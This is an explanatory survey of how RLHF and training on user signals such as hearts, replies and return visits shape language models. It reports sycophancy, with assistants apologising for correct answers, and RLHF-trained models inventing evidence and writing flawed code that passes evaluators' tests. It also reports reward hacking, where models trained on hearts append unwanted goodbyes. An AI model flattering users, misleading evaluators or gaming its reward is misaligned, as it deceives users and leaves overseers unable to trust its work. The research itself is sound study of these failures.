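Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's score is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Collecting more labels measures this wrong preference more precisely but doesn't correct it. With 1,000 labels a developer can measure the 60% to within about 3 points, and with 100,000 to within 0.3 points. Majority voting increases the error, since the agreeing answer wins 65% of the time with three annotators and 68% with five.

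*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found something similar with AI judges. A model trained on the pooled judgements of several evaluators got better at school mathematics at first. With further training, its accuracy fell while the pooled score kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

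The team then checked whether human comparisons encourage this, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others were equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

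In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the workers weren't the users being flattered, those who chose wrongly probably did so because they couldn't tell which answer was true. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

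It is less clear how much a model changes when it is trained on such scores. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when to expect each result.

Their argument starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers score 0.41 higher, as in the example above. The best policy agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.2 and 94% at β = 0.1, so a small β turns a modest majority among the annotators into near-certain agreement by the model. If 60% of annotators had preferred the correction, agreement at β = 0.1 would have fallen to 0.4%.

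Whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher. With a strong KL penalty, their average scores determine the result. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Sycophancy barely changes when the reference model already puts almost all its probability on one answer, because there is little left to shift.

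Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. These opposite changes can offset each other in an overall figure, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

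Experiments from late 2026 cast doubt on how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and spared the user's feelings when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest later increases, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came in a final stage that used verifiable rewards.

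*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five model families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. This conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose base models abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases. The measures differ, since Yao and colleagues separated how far a user's claim moves the model's answer from how firmly the model held that answer. Base models are also hard to test this way because they tend to continue the text of a conversation rather than reply to the user.

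These results make it hard to argue that human comparisons are the main source of sycophancy, at least in open models. But the comparisons could still contribute. The three models that Yang and colleagues tested were trained with DPO or a variant, not with reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the example answers for fine-tuning came from a chatbot trained with RLHF, they could have passed on its sycophancy. And as Sharma and colleagues point out, training against a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, whatever its origin.

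### Length and formatting

RLHF can also amplify a weak preference for longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this effect in *A Long Way to Go*, using WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. Annotators had chosen the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In a reward model trained on those choices, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 among answers to the same question. PPO against that reward model then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When the team compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

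The amplification began in the reward model. It predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly, and for most training pairs it never learned to score one answer much above the other. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and most of the model's confident predictions followed it, including the wrong ones. The policy could then raise its score by producing longer answers, which is easier than producing better-informed ones.

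The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges, used in place of people, preferred the resulting answers to the fine-tuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. A developer who saw only these win rates could easily have concluded that the reward model had learned about quality.

Balancing the comparisons by length removed the correlation with length in WebGPT, but the reward model also lost nearly everything else it had learned. Its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked much better on a set of technical questions labelled by upvotes. The policy's answers became shorter than those of the fine-tuned model, and AI judges preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.

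Even a small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to favour certain formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested reward models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. A model trained on data without lists favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. When the team added pairs in which the list won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with these reward models used more lists and bold text than the model they started from.

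Some of this comes from the reward models rather than the annotators. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of four reward models. The reward models agreed with the human majority about lists in roughly 85% of cases, but disagreed with it about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, so a slight tilt in the data was again enough to produce a bias. The preference for lists seems to come from people, while much of the preference for jargon arises when a reward model generalises from their choices.

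Preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake, either. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human comparisons, 31.2% of the annotators' written reasons concerned verbosity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with the answers they rated highly. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although it wasn't mentioned in the survey. But participants who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. People differ in how much detail they want, and a reward model that has learned "longer is better" will favor long answers for all of them.

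### Work that people can't check in time

Readers find it much harder to notice that a convincing argument is false than to see that an answer is too long. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could check a model's work before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They could see the model's answer and its argument for it. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined the right answers from readers who had no time limit in the first task and from a much larger set of tests in the second.

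The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the way students in a pilot study had checked programs.

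| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, but a developer who relied on these evaluators would have reported a gain of 6 to 14 points. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

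The trained models invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, while the original models had sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the students' tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. A wrong program from the original model passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

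When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming reward was crude, and a serious developer would use more than two tests. The reading result is harder to dismiss because both reward models were trained on ordinary human judgements, in one case made without a time limit.

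A rater who spends ten minutes on an answer can judge only how good it looks after ten minutes. If a flaw takes an hour to find, the policy loses no reward for it, so training doesn't discourage it. Hiding a mistake can then get as much reward as fixing it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning makes any behavior that won approval more common. Developers can't rely on their own spot checks either, because the same persuasive answers can mislead them too.

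Giving people more time to judge helps only up to a point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. To find out whether people are approving bad work, a developer needs some tasks whose right answers it can establish another way.

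### One score for people who disagree

Even careful, well-informed annotators can want different things. Suppose 55% of users want a one-line answer to a question and 45% want a full guide. The model could write either of these, a good half-page answer, or a rambling half-page answer.

| Answer | Rank for the 55% | Rank for the 45% | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 4 | 55% |
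| Good half page | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Rambling half page | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Full guide | 4 | 1 | 45% |

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the good half page gets the highest score, although it is nobody's first choice and a majority prefers the one-line answer. It gains from beating the rambling version every time. If the developer drops the rambling version, the one-line answer wins 55% of its comparisons, the half page 50% and the guide 45%. Although the annotators' preferences haven't changed, the reward model now favours the majority's choice, and with a small β the policy almost never writes the guide.

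*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the general rule that a single score fitted to mixed preferences ranks answers by *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this describes an idealised case. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons and has to generalise between prompts, so its actual voting rule is harder to determine. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists problems to expect from such a rule, including dissatisfied majorities and rare but important preferences lost in averaging. Annotators who understand the rule could also shape the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

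Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one option is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and appears to be worth 0 in the rest. The first option wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average. Similarly, if 60% of users slightly prefer jokes in medical advice and 40% find them distressing, most comparisons will favor advice with jokes.

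The result depends on who the annotators are as well as how the developer combines their choices. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of the annotators who produced OpenAI's published data were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of its annotators were white. OpenAI also selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Some experiments found that ChatGPT's models became more politically biased after RLHF, but nobody has established whether the choice of annotators caused this.

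The standard reward model treats a minority's choices as mistakes when they differ from the majority's. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the most likely single reward function is often not the best one for any individual. Collecting more labels from the same population can't fix this, because each group's share of the labels will stay the same.

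### What better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address, and fundamental ones, which would require an approach other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

| Fault | Their classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative or prejudiced annotators | Tractable | Developers can select and train them better |
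| Careless mistakes | Tractable, though marginal | Better working conditions and checks reduce them |
| Annotators can't see everything relevant | Tractable | Developers can show them more |
| People can't judge very difficult work | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
| People can be misled | Fundamental | Training keeps finding what persuades them |
| One score can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | People's values conflict |

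Instructions can prevent only some sycophancy. A developer can tell annotators not to reward flattery, but an annotator who believes the same myth as the user will still mark a correction as wrong.

Better guidelines are the least expensive remedy. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in a dataset where an AI judge had rated truthfulness, honesty and two other qualities separately, and the average decided the winner. They thought the separate ratings might be the reason. Instructions can help a reward model too. When Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, it selected less sycophantic answers. Without that request, the reward model did poorly on the hardest misconceptions. When it selected from 4,096 answers to each, written by a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of the selected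 answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

Developers can also correct a known bias directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. Using this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

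Expert annotators should help most where ordinary ones lack knowledge, but expertise isn't enough without time to use it, as the programming students showed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when annotators judge answers to their own prompts, because people who hold a false belief are likely to reward an answer that agrees with it. Anthropic's annotators judged answers within their own conversations. Having someone else compare the answers would be a simple change, but the conjecture is untested.

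AI assistance could help people check work while leaving the decision to them. A model might criticise an answer, write tests for a program, break a long task into parts or debate another model in front of the annotator. Wen and colleagues suggest these methods but didn't test them, and note that most earlier work hadn't measured whether they expose subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds only obvious mistakes would save time but miss these subtle errors, which are the worst problem.

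When people disagree, developers can avoid fitting a single score to everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer, which at least shows where people may disagree. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a separate reward model for each person, or for each cluster of people with similar tastes. One person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model, so the models share what they learn about answers in general and differ only in how they weigh it.

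In the earlier example, separate models could give some users one line and others the full guide. That works for length, but a company has only one policy on topics such as abortion or on when to refuse a request. It still has to combine the groups' preferences, and more data can't determine which rule for combining them is fair. An explicit rule at least lets people see the choice and argue about it. Personal reward models also carry a risk, because a model that learns each user's tastes will learn which users like to be agreed with.

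## How user behaviour is turned into a training signal

Developers pay annotators for every judgement they make on users' behalf, but users also react to answers at no charge. They tap a heart, ask for another version, correct a mistake, keep or delete suggested code, and either return the next day or don't. Several companies now train models on behavioural signals like these.

Developers train on user behaviour partly because it is cheaper than paying people to rank answers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. The team used signals from the app because having contractors rank tens of thousands of answers for each system was slow and expensive. User behaviour can also supply much more data. *Improving Cursor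 Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the AI code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or reject each suggestion they see. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts in total.

The signals also come from the people the product is for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, argues that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Users also react to the current model, whereas a batch of annotators' comparisons can take weeks to arrive, by which time the model has changed.

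Video sites and social networks have long trained their recommender systems on clicks, views and likes, and Han and colleagues present their method as a continuation of that work. Unlike a recommender, which chooses among items that other people have made, a language model writes its own text, so training can produce answers that fit the signal and that nobody would otherwise have written.

### What users do and what it can mean

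Signals differ in how often they occur, how soon they arrive and how much they reveal about a particular answer. Some of the figures below come from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, and from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Signal | How common | Delay | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's answers | Seconds or minutes | It can express thanks or a good mood |
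| Continued conversation | Known for every answer | Minutes | People leave when they have what they need, and reply when they are annoyed |
| Regeneration | Known for every answer with a "retry" button | Seconds | The user may only want to see an alternative |
| Rephrasing or correction | About a quarter of users' messages in WildChat | Until the next message | The user may have changed their mind |
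| Accepted code | Known for every suggestion shown | Seconds, or up to an hour for larger edits | People accept code before they have tested it |
| Return visit | Known for every user | A day to a month | It reflects the whole product |

The more deliberate signals tend to be rarer. Every answer either gets a reply or doesn't, but the reason is usually unclear and may have nothing to do with the answer. When Irvine and colleagues delayed Chai's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A reward model that takes only text as input has no information about the delay, so the delay's effect is noise in its training signal.

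### The recipe

In most projects, the developer picks a signal and labels each answer in the product's logs 1 if the signal followed and 0 if it didn't. The developer then trains a classifier to predict the probability of a 1 from the conversation and the answer. As with a reward model trained on comparisons, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the observed outcome.

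The developer can use the predicted probability as a reward in reinforcement learning. The developer can also use it to pick the best of several answers before the user sees one, or to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. An A/B test then compares the new model with the old one on randomly chosen groups of users.

An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the choice. A user usually sees one answer, and may give it a heart because of the answer itself, the topic, an earlier turn or the user's own temperament. To test how much the missing second answer matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than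 one trained in the usual way, and the gap narrowed with more data.

This result is encouraging, but the labels in the test came from people who compared two answers to one prompt. Users' reactions also depend on the rest of the conversation, which the test leaves out.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal because it was plentiful in absolute terms, clearly positive and correlated with users staying. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers they gave a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, while a similar increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds.

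Only about one in 1,000 ordinary answers has a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% did. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The team used this set to train a classifier based on Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When given one answer with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. The two answers usually came from different conversations, so some of that success may reflect topics and moods rather than the quality of answers.

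The classifier predicted well which models would receive more hearts. When the team scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts found in A/B tests. However, none of those models had been directly optimised for hearts, so the result gives little evidence about whether the scores stay accurate once a policy is trained on them.

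Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a safety reward. At each step the policy wrote four answers, and training used the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
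|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the A/B test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each group in the A/B test sent at least a million prompts, so the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts and the most heavily trained version roughly 1,280. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts.

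Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heavily trained one. Those percentages depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so the differences between the scores are more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the most heavily trained version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 for the middle version implies about 52%.

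In return, users mostly got a change of tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones and tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

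The extra hearts also probably would not keep people using the product. A 28% increase takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the link between hearts and retention in Meta's own regression were causal, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The link may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

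The versions trained on hearts started ending conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user greeted the version with the lower heart weight partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times to the most heavily trained version, and it replied with a goodbye each time.

This happened because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat that went well. The last message of such a chat is likely to be a farewell, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The heart was attached to the farewell even though the user was satisfied with the whole conversation. The classifier therefore learned a real correlation in the logs between farewells and hearts.

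Reinforcement learning could then raise the score by training the model to add a farewell, which is much easier than giving someone a satisfying conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since a question keeps the chat open. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour like this, which earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

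Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the model repeated its goodbyes. But about three fifths of the increase in "bye" had occurred at the lower weight. The A/B test alone couldn't expose the problem because it counted hearts, which increased. The team found it by reading the answers. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit a goodbye where the user expects one, but they haven't tested this.

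### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

User behaviour played a smaller part in training in a larger Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's stated goal was engagement. Starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

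The team measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. With daily periods, a user active on three of the seven days scores 0.43. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Depth alone can mislead. If one user sends ten messages and another sends two, the average is six, and driving the second user away raises it to ten.

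Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both breadth and depth in week-long A/B tests. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, and the largest increase in depth for any version was 19.4%. Some of the progress came from adding pictures rather than from changing how the model talked. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Version 10, which let the model decide to add pictures itself and included other changes, raised breadth by another 2.1%.

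Specialisation made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on one programming benchmark, compared with 86.0%. But the model became much better at staying in character. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

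Meta had reactions from millions of users, but it based the main reward on paid annotators' comparisons of how engaging answers were. The team trained classifiers to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes. It used only two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, and only to help choose example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues explain that the signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

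User traffic was more useful as a source of prompts. In one A/B test, the team compared two copies of the same model trained on prompts from different periods. The copy trained on conversations with the latest model had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the copy trained on conversations with earlier versions. A developer can get this benefit from its logs without using anybody's reaction as a measure of quality.

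However, training on real conversations can carry a model's old habits into the next version. Nie and colleagues tried to keep the model from using more emojis by removing them from its answers before the reward model scored the text. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in its prompts.

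### Reward models that expired within weeks

Nie and colleagues had to keep collecting new comparisons from annotators. The batches came about a month apart, and they tested each reward model on the next batch before training on that batch. Annotators judged answers in existing conversations for some of the data, and for the rest they chatted with a character and judged its answers as they went.

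| Latest batch in training | Existing chats, that batch | Existing chats, next batch | Live chats, that batch | Live chats, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Two of the three reward models were practically useless on the next month's live chats, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training on the new batch restored accuracy with little loss on older batches. The guidelines for annotators had changed little, so the drop more likely came from changes in the conversations and in the answers being compared. A team that trains for engagement this way needs new human labels about once a month, however much traffic it has.

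### The failure of version 12

Before each release, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's answer above the old version's. Successful versions typically won 50–65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on user conversations, which looked like the best result yet, but in the A/B test, breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Version 12 had won only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's own testers, which was a warning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun giving answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, which is the over-optimisation seen in laboratory experiments. Emoji use had also jumped around this version.

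The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a danger sign and tries to keep the win rate under 65%, ideally at 60%. Under this rule, a developer may have to reject a model because its score is too high. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and engagement improved again, but the evidence for those particular numbers is thin, since they rest on one failure in eight releases.

Nie and colleagues cite the failure as one reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. They also found four biases in the signals.

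| Bias | What users do | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer | Long answers score better than questions |
| Ending bias | They give a thumbs-up at the end, among thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells score well |
| Uneven ratios | They react positively at very different rates in, say, romantic role-play and image requests | The type of chat predicts the label |
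| Confounding context | They react according to how they already felt | The mood of earlier turns predicts the label |

The ending bias is the same fault that produced the goodbyes in Meta's other project. The patterns in the bottom two rows could also distort the policy, because the classifier's score depends on the answer as well as the earlier conversation. If the classifier associates romance with positive reactions, a reply can presumably raise its score by turning romantic. A score that depended only on the earlier conversation would not have this effect, because it would add the same amount to every possible answer and leave the best policy unchanged.

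More data wouldn't remove these biases, just as it wouldn't remove annotators' shared mistakes. Selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning is safer than reinforcement learning because it limits how far the classifier's mistakes can shift the policy, though it doesn't correct them.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai's experiments show that results depend heavily on the choice of signal. Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would ask for the answer to be regenerated, or both. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four answers for each reply and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Each new user stayed on one version of the chatbot for 30 days.

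| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three signals, predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Conversation length takes hours to measure and retention takes a month, but a developer who looked only at length would have chosen the worst signal for retention. The retention figures have margins of about ±4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

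Star ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5% of answers, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether an answer would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. One that predicted whether it would get at least three stars increased conversation length by 9.8%, apparently because avoiding bad answers mattered more than seeking excellent ones.

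Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times as large added about 5. This favours signals that are free to collect. Chai applied very little optimisation pressure, because picking the best of four answers limits the KL divergence to 0.64 per reply. Its results therefore don't show what would happen after thousands of steps of training a policy against the same reward models.

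Even mild selection on the wrong signal can have bad effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. Its reward models chose among 20 candidate replies. Crowd-workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked both for controversial and unfriendly content.

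| What the reward model predicts | Lead over the usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. Selecting replies that people would answer made the chatbot more provocative without making people like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that users who feel provoked write back. Requiring the user's answer to be joyful halved the controversial replies. The researchers point out that this requirement could also steer a chatbot away from serious subjects, including a user's bad day or a social injustice.

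Return visits avoid some of this trouble because they reflect the whole experience, but they are slow to measure and hard to trace to a particular answer. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used next-day return visits to improve Ash, a mental-health chatbot, by changing its written instructions but not the model's weights. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed up to three new sets of instructions. After clinical review, the team ran an A/B test for about 48 hours and excluded any version that did worse on separate tests of safety or sycophancy. If any remaining version increased return visits, the team adopted the one that increased them most.

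Zhu and colleagues estimated a total increase of 13.2%, or about 1.8% for each of the seven changes they adopted. Multiplying the gains measured in each cycle gives 29.4%, which is too high because the version that wins a noisy test usually wins partly by chance. The 13.2% estimate corrects for this selection effect, which also inflates the top scores from a reward model. Only two of the eight cycles produced a clear result on their own.

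They chose return visits over clinical measures, such as a standard depression questionnaire, because the app records visits automatically and many users don't complete surveys. On Ash, people who engaged more tended to improve more on that questionnaire. This supports the choice only weakly, because people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, and a link found among existing users can change once the developer tries to increase engagement.

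### Learning from what users write back

A written reply can explain what was wrong with a response, while a heart or a return visit yields only one bit of information. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Users tried again with a correction or clarification in 26.5% of the messages, repeated the request without adding anything in 4.8%, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, attempts to correct the model made up 83% of users' messages.

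Those counts are approximate, because feedback is difficult to find in ordinary conversation. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a set of chats from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and marked every user message that contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than Jin's classifier, found 36% of those messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

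Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both datasets, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also less well written. Many LMSYS users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training that encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones had mixed results. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved. Vicuna-7B, another small open model, scored 26.0 on a benchmark of difficult real requests before this training, but 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback and 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback.

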